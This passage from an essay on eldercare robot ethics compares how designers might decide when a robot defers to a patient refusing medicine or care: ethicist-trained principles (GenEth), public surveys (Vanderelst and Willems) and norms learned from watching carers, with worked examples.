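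The Andersons also describe an imagined day in EthEl's life. A resident who is busy talking says he will take his medicine later, and the robot accepts this. It comes back at the time when, according to a doctor, he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. He ignores the robot, so it explains the problem and then tells a nurse. This seems a sensible way to treat a distracted man, but it is harder to defend when someone has heard the explanation and still says no.

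Under the Nao principle, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. Unlike MedEthEx's principle, it doesn't also require that the refusal be less than fully autonomous. The Andersons assumed that the robot's patients were competent adults, but their competence doesn't protect their refusals under this principle. The 82-year-old woman who understands her tablet and doesn't want it could refuse it from a human nurse advised by MedEthEx, but the robot would report her if the missed dose could harm her.

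GenEth (2014) generalized the method. It starts with no fixed list of duties and builds one as an ethicist enters cases. The Andersons and the roboticist Vincent Berenz then used it for a robot with a wider range of tasks, which they built in both simulated and physical form (*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, 2018).

### Working through the tablet case

The value-driven robot chooses among six actions: charging its battery, reminding, engaging with a person who has been still for too long, warning, notifying an overseer, and looking for another task. It describes its situation with ten true-or-false statements, such as "low battery" and "refused medication", which the researchers call *perceptions*. A decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) uses these perceptions to score each action on seven duties. The learned principle then ranks the actions from best to worst.

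*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz) gives scores that fit the moment when a reminder is due. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) prints the principle's ten clauses, u1 to u10. The last column below shows the bounds in u5.

| Duty | Remind | Notify | Difference | Bound in u5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
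| Honour commitments | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Maintain readiness | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Minimize harm to the patient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximize good to the patient | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimize non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Prevent persistent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every difference meets its bound, so reminding is preferable to notifying. Reminding is slightly worse on readiness and at least as good on everything else. The differences also satisfy u3, which requires a gain in autonomy, and u8, which requires a gain in honouring commitments. Notifying is not preferable under any clause, because it is 2 points worse on commitments and every clause allows a shortfall of at most 1 point there.

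Once the woman says no, "reminded" and "refused medication" are both true, and the scores change. The table below omits non-interaction and immobility, on which every action scores 0, and the actions of charging and engaging, which both rank low.

| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
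| Look for another task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remind again | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Notifying is now preferable to reminding because it is 2 points better on harm, and clause u7 requires a difference of only 1, however much more notifying violates autonomy. But warning ranks first overall, because it prevents as much harm as notifying and violates autonomy less. In this system, warning means telling the woman that the robot will notify an overseer if she keeps refusing, so it is partly a threat. Notifying would rank first only if another perception, "ignored warning", became true. Liao and colleagues describe the robot as notifying an overseer when the person has not responded positively to a warning.

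Looking for another task is the robot's closest option to accepting her refusal, and it ranks below both warning and notifying. A higher score for autonomy could not change this, because outside the two clauses about immobility, no clause lets the preferable action be worse on harm by even 1 point. Autonomy can decide between two actions that prevent harm equally well, as it does between warning and notifying, but it can't outweigh harm. This is a much stronger position than saying ethicists agree that harm sometimes comes first.

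The result depends heavily on the harm scores. If they are all set to 0, which seems about right for vitamin D, the robot ranks looking for another task first and leaves the woman alone. But none of the ten perceptions records which medicine she has refused, so the decision tree must give vitamin D and an anti-seizure drug the same scores. The Nao robot of 2010 had fewer duties but could distinguish between such medicines, because a doctor had specified how much harm a missed dose could do. A designer could restore this distinction by adding a perception such as "missing this dose is dangerous".

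The limited set of actions is a safeguard, however. The robot can nag, threaten to tell someone and then do so, but it can't withhold anything, hide a tablet in food or use force. Its typical error is therefore to escalate a refusal it should have accepted. She then loses some privacy, and the robot may wrongly override her wishes if she has asked it to tell nobody, but the decision about the tablet stays with humans.

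### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons devised an *Ethical Turing Test* to evaluate GenEth. An ethicist and the machine respond to the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. The Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and most of them agreed with it on every question.

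One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers (85%), with individual rates from 75% to 89%. That is still well above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

About 60% of the questions came from the cases GenEth had learned from, and the learner always reproduces the verdicts in those cases. These questions usefully test whether other ethicists share the project's verdicts, but not whether the principle works in new situations. The remaining 40% is about 11 questions, or fewer than three for each domain. The Andersons suggest that rewording the questions to point more clearly to the ethical features would raise the agreement. It probably would, but partly because the ethicists would have less work to do in identifying those features themselves.

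The ethicists disagreed most about the question of deference itself, which is whether a health care worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons find this less worrying because people are less likely to use machines in such a sensitive area, and they point to the clearer agreement on medication reminders. But the two areas overlap, because as soon as the woman refuses her tablet, the robot has to decide whether to accept a refusal of treatment.

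Agreement with experts also doesn't show that this kind of principle is the right one. *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (Pontier and Hoorn, 2012) describes a moral reasoner that combined duties with utilitarianism and a network model of the mind, and its decisions also matched those of expert ethicists in health cases. Two different systems can agree on the cases chosen for testing and still make different decisions in someone's home.

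### What to do when ethicists disagree

The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. This position is attractive because it stops a programmer from settling a moral controversy for everyone who buys the robot. The Andersons expect such disagreement to be uncommon in the areas where people will use robots, because people agree more easily on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. When ethicists do disagree, GenEth can show whether the disagreement concerns the relevant features, their degree or their relative importance.

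But ethicists already disagree about missed medicine. Sorell and Draper would leave the decision about a missed tablet with the older person, whereas in the Andersons' example the robot should notify an overseer. They would probably agree about a third missed dose of an anti-seizure drug in someone who seems confused, and about a missed dose of vitamin D. They seem to disagree about the many cases in between, where a competent person refuses something moderately useful.

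When ethicists disagree, the robot still has to decide, since doing nothing after a refusal is itself deferring. The Andersons' rule could mean that nobody should deploy a robot in areas without consensus, and they say that deploying one there would be unwise. Taken literally, this would rule out reminder robots for almost everyone, since anyone who takes medicine may one day refuse it.

Michael Anderson suggests picking either action if duties are closely tied when time runs out. He quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that "Ethics is what you do when you run out of time." This is reasonable when the robot has to choose which of two residents to visit first. It is less reasonable when a resident refuses something, because the robot can still notify someone an hour later but can't take back a message it has sent. A better tiebreaker would be to accept the refusal if waiting is safe,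 and to notify someone if waiting could cause serious harm.

It is also unclear who counts as an ethicist. Susan Anderson wants applied ethicists who know the relevant area, and says they have expertise that others lack. Michael Anderson argues that most people's intuitive decisions are partial and inconsistent, and that someone who has spent a career on ethics is likely to see more. He seems right about consistency and about spotting relevant features, but his argument is less convincing about how much a missed tablet should matter to this particular woman, who has lived with her illness for years. Susan Anderson has since accepted a role for public opinion on new technologies such as driverless cars. The next section covers public opinion as a source of guidance.

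### Who assigns the scores

Ethicists can agree that preventing some harm justifies a warning and still disagree about whether a missed tablet is "some harm". The method shifts much of the moral disagreement to how cases are scored, where it is easier to overlook. The value-driven robot gets its scores from a decision tree that the program learned from the project ethicist's examples. The earlier Nao robot calculated them from the overseer's estimates.

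The woman supplies none of these numbers. If the drug makes her too drowsy to read, she might reasonably give it a much lower score for good than her doctor would. She might also mind a call to her daughter far more than a call to a nurse, but "notify" has the same autonomy score for both. Letting her set some of the scores when the robot arrives would be an improvement and would fit the prior agreements that Draper and Sorell recommend.

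The Andersons' best reply is that anyone can inspect the reasoning. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), GenEth can show how two options compare on each feature and which principle it used to choose between them. Its designers can also trace each clause to the cases it came from. Few other methods make it so easy to find which score to dispute. In the tablet case, the nurse could see that the robot warned the woman rather than leaving her alone because of a 2-point advantage on harm, and could then object that the harm score was wrong for vitamin D.

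### False perceptions and a correct principle

Even a perfect principle can produce the wrong action if the robot misreads the situation. Suppose the woman is hard of hearing and misses the warning. The robot records "ignored warning" and notifies an overseer, which would be the right action if she had heard it. Or suppose she refuses the tablet because she has already taken it without the robot noticing. The robot records "refused medication" and threatens to report her, even though she refused to avoid an overdose.

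The basic version of the system treats every perception as a fact. It has no equivalent of *p*, the probability that deferring would be a mistake, so it can't require more certainty before a more intrusive action. The Andersons accept in the GenEth paper that probability and time matter, but think both may belong in the parts of the robot that calculate the scores, which is reasonable provided someone builds those parts.

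Liao and colleagues add a partial remedy. In their example, the robot perceives that its battery is both low and fully charged. It also perceives that the battery is behaving abnormally, so it rejects "fully charged" and keeps "low battery". This kind of reasoning can catch perceptions that contradict each other, but it would miss a false "ignored warning" because nothing else the robot perceives conflicts with it. The simplest protection against that mistake is for the robot to ask the woman whether she heard the warning.

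None of the ten perceptions covers decision-making capacity, so a considered refusal and one made in feverish confusion get the same scores. *Implementing ProSocial Rule Bending in Eldercare Robot Environment* argues more broadly that rules set in advance can guarantee ethical behaviour only in fairly small, closed systems whose possible states the designers know. Susan Anderson replies that robots will work in particular domains with a limited number of relevant features. That might be true of a medicine dispenser, but it isn't true of a home where people get confused, change their minds and forget their hearing aids.

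### Later work

More recent projects use ethical expertise in other ways. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) drew on virtue ethics, which judges conduct by character, to build a system with a character that designers can adjust to suit the place where the robot works. They tested it on a simulated elder-care robot. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) had two focus groups of technology ethicists check a list of values for human-robot interaction, then put the list into a web tool called the HRI Value Compass. These ethicists helped identify what matters but, unlike the Andersons' ethicists, did not have to say which action was right. Respess and colleagues suggest giving care robots the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which bases a moral judgment on a person's character or intentions, the act and its results.

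Some companion robots now rely on large language models. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger, 2026) describes one of them, ElliQ, a talking robot for older people who live alone. A robot with such a model can ask the woman why she doesn't want the tablet and interpret her answer, which a robot limited to true-or-false perceptions cannot do. But the model has no short list of clauses that a nurse could check. The Andersons object to deep learning for this reason, and because such systems learn from data that nobody has vetted.

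The two approaches could work together. A language model could talk to the woman and fill in the scores, and a learned principle could then determine whether the robot may notify anyone. Her nurse could still inspect the principle, but the scores would depend on how accurately the language model interpreted what she said.

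## Taking the rule from what the public accepts

Ethicists disagree about many cases where a patient refuses moderately useful medicine, so the Andersons' method gives the robot no rule for those cases. Designers could ask the public instead. Dieter Vanderelst, then at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and Jurgen Willems, then at the University of Hamburg, argued for this in Robohub's *Survey* (2016). They objected that academics, engineers and lawmakers dominate the discussion of robot ethics, although care robots will succeed only if users accept them.

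The method has four steps:

1. List concrete actions that the robot could take.
2. Describe a situation, and vary how much is at stake.
3. Ask people which actions are permissible in each version.
4. Program the robot with only those rules that nearly everyone accepts.

Respondents judge the actions directly, and the designer derives the rules from their answers, so nobody has to score harm or autonomy the way the Andersons' ethicists do.

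### Twelve actions and eight conditions

The survey Vanderelst and Willems published in 2020 used the case of Annie, who refuses the medicine her doctor has prescribed. It offered 12 possible responses in two lists.

| Actions that may violate privacy | Actions that may violate autonomy |
| --- | --- |
| Take no action | Accept her decision |
| Record the refusal in a private file for emergencies | Ask her again |
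| Text a trusted person she has chosen | Refuse her other orders until she takes the medicine |
| Text her doctor | Cut off television, radio and internet until she takes it |
| Text people her doctor has chosen | Restrict where she can go until she takes it, for example by blocking a doorway |
| Text people who have asked to know about problems | Restrain her and give it by force |

Annie cannot change either of the last two lists of people to text.

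Respondents first ranked the actions in each list by how badly each one violated Annie's privacy or autonomy. They then read eight versions of the story and marked every action they considered permissible. In each version, Annie would develop a different condition if she did not take the medicine. Vanderelst and Willems measured the severity of each condition with *disability weights*, which run from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). The conditions were mild vision impairment (0.003), mild anxiety (0.030), severe neck pain (0.229), severe diarrhoea (0.247), migraine (0.441), severe Parkinson's disease (0.574), severe depression (0.658) and acute schizophrenia (0.778).

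The researchers recruited respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They kept 223 of the 304 who finished. They dropped anyone who failed a control question, and anyone whose internet address was outside the United States or appeared more than once.

### How much the respondents agreed

To measure agreement on the rankings, Vanderelst and Willems used *Kendall's W*, which is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking and 0 when there is no overall agreement. For *m* people ranking *n* actions,

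*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)).

Each action's total is the sum of the ranks it received, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If three people rank three actions identically, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, so *S* is 18 and *W* is 1. If one of them swaps the last two actions, the totals are 3, 7 and 8, and *W* falls to 0.78.

Agreement (*W*) was 0.64 for autonomy but only 0.37 for privacy. Most people probably agree that holding someone down is worse than turning off the television. They differ more over whether it is worse to text Annie's doctor or her best friend.

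Agreement on what is permissible was also mixed. For about half of the 96 pairings of twelve actions with eight conditions, more than 75% of respondents gave the same answer. Differences in the rankings did not explain the disagreement over the rest, because agreement was no higher when the researchers took each person's own ranking into account. Two people can therefore agree about how intrusive an action is and still disagree about whether the robot may take it.

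Higher stakes seem to increase people's willingness to let the robot tell someone more than their willingness to let it control Annie, although the evidence for this difference is borderline (*p* = 0.054). In the study's regression, the average share of respondents who accepted a privacy action rose from about 45% for the mildest condition to 67% for the most severe, while the share who accepted an autonomy action rose from 32% to 43%.

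### The five rules

Vanderelst and Willems extracted five rules:

1. The robot should always ask again.
2. It should never restrain the patient.
3. If the patient faces acute schizophrenia, it should always take some action.
4. If the condition is severe, it should record the refusal and inform the doctor, a trusted person or both.
5. If the condition is less severe, it should never constrain the patient's autonomy.

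"Severe" here means the three conditions with the highest weights, and "less severe" means the four with the lowest. Migraine falls between the two groups, so only the first two rules apply to it.

The bans follow from the answers more directly than the instructions do. If nearly everyone thinks restraint is impermissible, the robot should not restrain anyone. But if nearly everyone thinks asking again is permissible, it follows only that the robot *may* ask again. The fourth rule has the same problem, since people who would let the robot text the doctor may not think it has to.

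The table below applies the rules to the 82-year-old woman's two tablets. It lists the anti-seizure drug as a severe case, which goes beyond the survey's evidence, because the survey covered only non-fatal conditions and missed doses of this drug can occasionally kill.

| Robot's action | Vitamin D | Anti-seizure drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask again | Required | Required |
| Record the refusal | No rule | Required |
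| Text her doctor or someone she has chosen | No rule | Required |
| Text her daughter, who has asked to be told but whom she has not chosen | No rule | No rule |
| Refuse her other orders | Unclear | No rule |
| Turn off the television or block the doorway | Forbidden | No rule |
| Use force | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The answer is "unclear" because the fifth rule forbids constraining her autonomy, but the actions Vanderelst and Willems cite to support it do not include refusing her other orders. For a woman who cannot leave her bed, a robot that won't bring water until she swallows a tablet may be worse than one that blocks the door.

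For vitamin D, the rules do well at keeping the robot from controlling her, but they make it ask again about a pill that a national panel advises against. Vanderelst and Willems note that respondents did not think a repeated request violated autonomy, though some researchers do. Asking once more seems harmless, but the rules set no limit on how often the robot asks, and a rule for a real robot would need one.

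For the anti-seizure drug, the rules require the robot to involve a human. This is sensible by the third missed evening dose, but the rules would also require it after the first, because the survey described a single refusal whose outcome was certain. In practice, the risk is small at first and grows with each missed dose.

### Who answered

The respondents were American internet users with a median age of 34. The oldest was 67, and few worked in health care. The 2016 proposal was to ask patients, families, caregivers and health professionals. Most of the respondents were in none of these groups, so their answers show what they would let a robot do to somebody else.

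Asking different people may change only some of the answers. *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home* reports how caregivers and medical staff responded to two dilemmas. In one, an older person does not take medicine despite a robot's reminders. In the other, a camera in the bathroom could detect falls, but the older person wants privacy. According to Zhong and Schmiedel's summary, the two groups made similar decisions about the medicine but had different priorities for the camera. Medical staff wanted the robot to stop filming as soon as the person asked, while caregivers considered watching part of their duty.

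Older people seem to support the ban on force. *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, describes interviews with 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, who heard a story about a robot nurse forcibly medicating a patient. The most common reactions were aversion, fear and unpleasantness, and many residents were so concerned about the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. In the team's first experiment, people judged robot nurses more harshly than human nurses for using force, but judged them equally when the nurse respected the patient's refusal.

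Vanderelst's team reached a broader conclusion, stated in the title of their 2024 paper, *Humans and robots are nearly ethically equivalent*. If that is right, designers can learn much from what people already accept from nurses, while holding the robot to a stricter standard on the use of force.

### What the short story left out

The respondents did not know why Annie refused, whether she had refused before or whether she had decision-making capacity. They also did not know who owned the robot, and ownership changed many people's answers in the poll reported by Robohub. They had to make their own assumptions, and Vanderelst and Willems suggest that different assumptions may explain some of the disagreement.

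Capacity is the most serious omission. Two of the three most severe conditions, depression and schizophrenia, can affect judgment. Some respondents may have accepted stronger measures because they doubted that Annie could decide for herself, not because the harm was greater. If so, it would be a mistake to apply their answers to a clear-headed woman who refuses an anti-seizure drug.

A disability weight is also an incomplete measure of the stakes, because it covers how severe a condition is but not how long it lasts. A migraine has almost twice the weight of severe neck pain, but a person loses about 0.001 years of healthy life to a one-day migraine (0.441 ÷ 365) and 0.229 years to a year of neck pain. The harm *D* in the earlier formula depends on both severity and duration, and respondents had to guess the duration.

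The list of actions also left out asking Annie for her reasons, explaining the risk and offering the medicine in another form, which many people might prefer to anything on the list. Respondents also could not give a verdict on hiding the medicine in her food. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence on deception, from a survey of ordinary adults and ethics experts about a robot that helps an older adult sort pills. When the older adult was doing badly at the task, the ordinary adults' answers were cautious about deception, as were the experts' under most of the ethical theories they applied.

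Asking people only whether an action is permissible can also hide a conflict in what they want. In *Ethics 4.0*, members of the public judged nurses and robots that either respected a patient's refusal of medicine or overrode it for the sake of the patient's health. They found respecting the refusal more morally acceptable and warmer, but they considered the nurses and robots that overrode it more competent and trustworthy. A company that surveyed people only about permissibility could therefore build a robot they trust less than one that overrides refusals.

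Vanderelst and Willems expect more agreement about a real robot in a particular setting. This is plausible, since people often dislike care robots in the abstract. In a survey in 27 European countries, cited in the 2016 article, over half of respondents wanted to ban robots from providing care. People also give more useful answers about concrete designs. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a study of robotic furniture for the home, participants talked more about when the system should start and how it should ask than about what it could do. They wanted it to get confirmation before it moved or closed a drawer. They welcomed unprompted help with routine tasks such as taking medicine, but otherwise often preferred the robot to wait for a request.

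Survey answers about one robot may not apply to another. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) found that caregivers rated robots that help patients into bed less favourably than other types. Their concerns included accidents and loss of control. A manufacturer that adds a lifting arm to a reminder robot would need to run a new survey.

### How many people are nearly everyone?

Vanderelst and Willems wanted rules with almost unanimous support, but the 75% level they report is well short of that. At that level, up to 55 of the 223 respondents could disagree with a rule, compared with 22 at a 90% threshold.

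About 48 of the 96 pairs pass at 75%, and a stricter threshold could only reduce that number. The ban on restraint is the rule most likely to pass a stricter threshold, because respondents agreed on it for all eight conditions. Permission to ask again would probably pass too, since the researchers describe this as "very acceptable". The fourth and fifth rules are less likely to pass.

A second sample could also easily move a borderline action across the threshold by chance, because a result of 75% from 223 respondents has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. That margin assumes a random sample, but the respondents were paid volunteers on a website.

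Another approach is to ask people for ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. In *When Robots Say No*, participants rate a robot's responses from 1 to 7 on items such as appropriateness, safety and trust. One of the benchmark's policies uses a statistical model of these ratings to decide when the robot should refuse and how it should word the refusal. Ratings show how strongly people feel, but averaging them can hide disagreement. If half the participants give an action 7 and half give it 1, the average is 4, the same as if everyone had given it 4.

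Whatever the threshold, respondents agreed least about controlling Annie in the cases where a wrong decision does the most harm. For the three most severe conditions, they split over whether the robot could restrict her in ways short of physical restraint and whether it could text people she had not chosen.

The threshold can vary by action. A designer could require 90% approval before the robot does something against the person's wishes. The robot would then leave the television on and not tell the daughter, even in the case of the anti-seizure drug, unless the woman had agreed otherwise. This makes wrongful overrides rarer but wrongful deference more common. That deference does less harm if the robot can still contact her doctor, which respondents accepted for the severe conditions.

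### Other people's idea of what is good for her

Philosophers who study robots that follow social norms have raised two objections that apply here. The first is that whoever selects the rules will choose ones they consider beneficial, and the robot will then impose those rules on people who never accepted them. This is paternalism even if the people choosing the rules mean well and the user ends up healthier.

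Who does the choosing can matter a great deal. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study in which researchers drew ten values from focus groups on care robots with caregivers and people receiving care. Experts from the care and robot industries then ranked technological innovation near the top and autonomy lower down, whereas the older people in the ACCOMPANY focus groups tended to put the person's own wishes first. In the Annie survey, the public chose among the actions, but the researchers had already chosen the actions, the conditions and the level of agreement that counted.

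The objection is much stronger against some of the five rules than others. A rule that the robot must ask the woman again, or must tell her doctor, imposes on her the respondents' view of what is good for her, while a ban on restraint limits only the robot. Public opinion therefore seems a better source for limits on what the robot may do to her than for duties to improve her health.

Even a ban can occasionally stop the robot from doing what the person wants. A man who knows that he skips his tablets when he is absorbed in a film might ask the robot to turn off the television until he takes them. The fifth rule would forbid this if his condition were mild, even though he asked for it. An exception for arrangements that the person has made and can cancel would solve the problem.

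### When the majority is wrong about the minority

The second objection is that majorities can silence minorities. If 51% of respondents want a rule and 49% do not, almost half of them will think a robot that follows the majority behaves wrongly. Requiring a much larger majority helps, but it can entrench what John Stuart Mill called "dead dogma", a belief that people hold because they have never had to question it. Large majorities have supported racial segregation and denied women the vote, and a widespread assumption that old people need managing could also pass a 90% threshold.

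The danger is greatest when the minority consists of the people the robot will care for. Suppose 200 people answer a survey, including 20 who receive care at home. All 20 reject a rule that lets the robot text relatives without permission, but 160 of the other 180 accept it. Overall approval is 80%, so the rule meets a 75% threshold even though every respondent it would apply to rejected it.

Supporters of surveys can reply that rules based on them, like the Andersons' principles, are easy to inspect. But this helps the woman only if someone shows her the rules and she can get them changed.

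Surveys are also easy to repeat. Vanderelst and Willems say they typically cost less than a dollar per response and take under a day, so designers could update the rules as opinions change. But survey respondents answer alone, with no chance to hear why an older person might object, whereas the ACCOMPANY participants discussed their cases in groups and often looked for compromises.

The best reply to the majority objection is to give more weight to people who receive care. If the 20 in the example counted for half of the result, approval would fall from 80% to 44% and the rule would fail. Alternatively, researchers could require a rule to pass in each group separately. Either method requires them to know who is answering. *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU* recorded respondents' age, household and work experience in health care, among other details, which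 allows some comparisons between groups. Researchers would also need many more respondents who receive care, because a result of 75% among only 20 people has a margin of error of about 19 points.

Some of the Finnish residents who needed the most care reacted less strongly to the story about forced medication, and "supposed they would get used to anything". Another problem with weighting, then, is that a survey would count their resignation as approval. This is a good reason to keep some protections, such as the ban on force, even if the people most affected stop insisting on them.

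The 2016 article suggested that if people disagreed widely, users might have to tune their robots substantially before deployment. About half of the 96 pairs fell short of 75% agreement, which suggests that such tuning may be needed. The disagreements also show what to ask the woman when her robot arrives. Someone should ask whether the robot may tell her daughter about a missed tablet, and whether her answer would change if the tablet prevented seizures, but nobody needs to ask whether the robot may hold her down.

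## Learning the rule from observed social norms

A robot in a care home could learn when to defer by watching how carers respond to refusals, rather than relying on surveys of what people would let a robot do. Carers deal with refused meals, baths and tablets every day, and a robot that observed enough of these refusals could work out the local custom and follow it. Nobody would have to write the whole rule in advance, and the robot would behave roughly as the people around it expect.

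### What makes a custom a norm

Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who studies norms, defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow as long as they believe that most others in their group follow it and that most others think they should. Suppose the carers in a home knock before entering a bedroom. If they would stop once they learned that nobody else knocks or thinks they should, knocking is a social norm there. A carer who would keep knocking anyway is following her own rule rather than a social norm.

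Both conditions concern beliefs, which a robot can't see. Watching carers knock gives it fairly good evidence that they believe other carers will knock, but much less evidence about whether they think anyone ought to.

Prohibitions are hard to learn from observation. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) points out that people who obey a prohibition usually do nothing visible. A robot could watch for a month without seeing a carer hold a resident down, and still not know whether the staff consider it forbidden or had no occasion to do it. This is a problem for a care robot because the most important rules about overriding people are prohibitions.

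Common behaviour can come from preference rather than a norm. Malle and colleagues give the example of beachgoers, who eat ice cream because they like it but queue for it because others expect them to. They suggest looking for behaviour that is uniform and requires people to give something up, as queuing does, since everyone in the queue would rather be served at once. By that test, a busy carer who waits outside while a resident undresses is probably following a norm.

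Disapproval is better evidence of a norm, but a robot sees it only after someone has broken one, and people rarely praise each other for following norms. In a well-run home, where the staff seldom break norms, the robot may have very little to learn from.

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) models how people distinguish norms from desires. The model treats a norm as a constraint that different people share in the same setting, and it predicted people's inferences very well. If carers with different temperaments all do the same thing, a norm is a likely explanation. But carers in one home also share a rota and a manager, which can make them act alike.

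### Rules with a context and a strength

A robot needs a format for storing the norms it learns. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) describe a norm by the community, the context, the action, how strongly people demand or forbid the action, and how many people comply. The strength can run from −1 for the firmest prohibition to +1 for the firmest requirement, with permission at 0. Bathing a resident who has said no might be rated −0.9 in a home where staff would report it and −0.3 in one where they would only frown.

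Social norms depend heavily on context. The researchers showed 80 people pictures of everyday scenes such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and asked what one is supposed to do or not allowed to do there. They took the ten most common answers of each type for each of eight scenes. Of the 80 requirements, 70 appeared for only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. None of the scenes was a care home, but the pattern suggests that a robot can't assume that what carers should do in the dining room also applies in the bathroom, though prohibitions seem to carry over somewhat better.

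Because watching leaves so much out, Malle and his co-authors in both papers want robots to start with some norms already in place. The 2020 paper sets out the process:

1. Researchers identify the norms for the robot's role. For a nurse's assistant, they would consult training materials and hospital manuals and interview the people involved.
2. Engineers put these norms into a program that has no body yet.
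3. The program plays a game with human users. Given a situation, it proposes what to do, and they tell it what is wrong with the proposal.
4. The researchers repeat the process with richer situations, including virtual reality, and deploy a physical robot only once it is reliable.

After that, the robot keeps learning from instruction, observation and correction. The order matters because a robot shouldn't learn about refusals by trial and error, which could mean bathing someone by force before finding out that people object.

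The starting norms also protect residents when the people a robot learns from behave badly. Taylor Olson, a researcher at Northwestern University, argues that a system that learns norms only from evidence has to "get lucky" with ethical inputs, and should therefore have moral guard rails. The ban on force that survey respondents supported is an obvious candidate. With that ban, a robot in a home where staff routinely force residents to bathe could learn when baths take place and what soap to use without learning to use force.

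### Learning from uncertain evidence

*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, gives an algorithm for learning norms. For each action in each context, the algorithm keeps an interval between 0 and 1. The lower end, α, is the support found so far for the norm. The upper end, β, is the most support the norm could still have, given the evidence against it. Before there is any evidence, the interval runs from 0 to 1.

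Each observation then moves both ends:

new α = *p*₁ × old α + *p*₂ × *e*

new β = *p*₁ × old β + *p*₂ × *e*

Here *e* is 1 if the observed person endorses the norm and 0 if not. (The full method also handles unclear observations.) The weights *p*₁ and *p*₂ add up to 1 and determine how much past evidence and the new observation each count.

Suppose *p*₂ is 0.1 and the norm is "carers may enter without knocking". The first carer walks in without knocking, which counts as an endorsement, so the interval becomes 0.1 to 1. The second carer knocks and waits, which makes it 0.09 to 0.9. Each observation shrinks the interval by a tenth, so after 30 observations it is about 0.04 wide. Its position shows roughly what share of people endorse the norm, and its width shows how much evidence there is. A robot could ask a nurse whenever the interval is still wide.

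The researchers tested the algorithm on two simulated learners that moved from a library into a boardroom. The evidence was people's answers about whether various actions were permitted in each place. Of these people, 42% said talking was permitted in the library, and all of them said it was permitted in the boardroom. The first learner always knew which room it was in, and its interval for talking in the library was 0.27 to 0.64. The second was unsure near the door, so it counted some of the boardroom evidence towards the library as well. Its interval was narrower, at 0.57 to 0.78, but excluded the true figure of 0.42.

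Sarathy and colleagues designed the second learner to show how two robots can come to disagree. Their result suggests that confusion about context can make a care robot more confident as well as wrong.

Another weakness is in what *e* stands for, because the method can count behaviour as endorsement. Someone sitting quietly in a library, for example, would be endorsing the rule of silence. The test didn't check this step, because its data were answers to a direct question about what is permitted. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) used the same format on the humanoid robot Pepper, which learned the norms of each new setting by active learning, meaning that it requested the information it needed. This avoids some of the guesswork about what behaviour means.

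### A hundred refused baths

In an invented example, a robot in a care home records 100 occasions on which a resident refuses a bath and notes whether the staff bathe the resident anyway.

| Shift | Refused baths | Staff override | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-staffed | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Fully staffed | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% |

A learner that ignores staffing counts 60 overrides in 100 refusals and infers that overriding is the norm. But the 60% depends on how often the home is short of staff. If fewer than a third of the refusals had come on short-staffed shifts, the same carers would have overridden fewer than half of all refusals, and the learner would have inferred that deferring is the norm.

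The order of events can also skew the learner's estimate. With *p*₂ fixed at 0.1, the last ten observations carry about 65% of the weight. If the estimate was 30% after a long run of full shifts, one bad week with nine overrides in ten refusals would raise it to about 70%.

Adding staffing to the context would make the learned rules match how staff behave, but one of those rules would be bad for a robot to follow. The robot may need more than a camera to detect a short shift, since a short-staffed bathroom can look like any other, but it could read the rota. It would then learn to defer to residents on full shifts and override them on short ones. It shouldn't follow the second rule, because a resident's claim to refuse a bath doesn't weaken when two carers call in sick.

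Somebody has to ask the carers whether they endorse the second rule or break a better one under pressure, because their behaviour alone can't show which. Suppose 18 of the 20 carers say in private that a refused bath should normally wait until the next day. Overriding refusals on short-staffed shifts then fails Malle and colleagues' definition of a norm, because carers do it but don't demand it of each other. Deferring meets the definition only on fully staffed shifts, so the record as a whole shows no settled norm for the robot to copy.

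The learner also ignores evidence from the residents. The table records 100 occasions on which a resident said no, but it counts only what the staff did next. If the relevant community includes the residents, their refusals should count as well.

### Making a robot keep its norms

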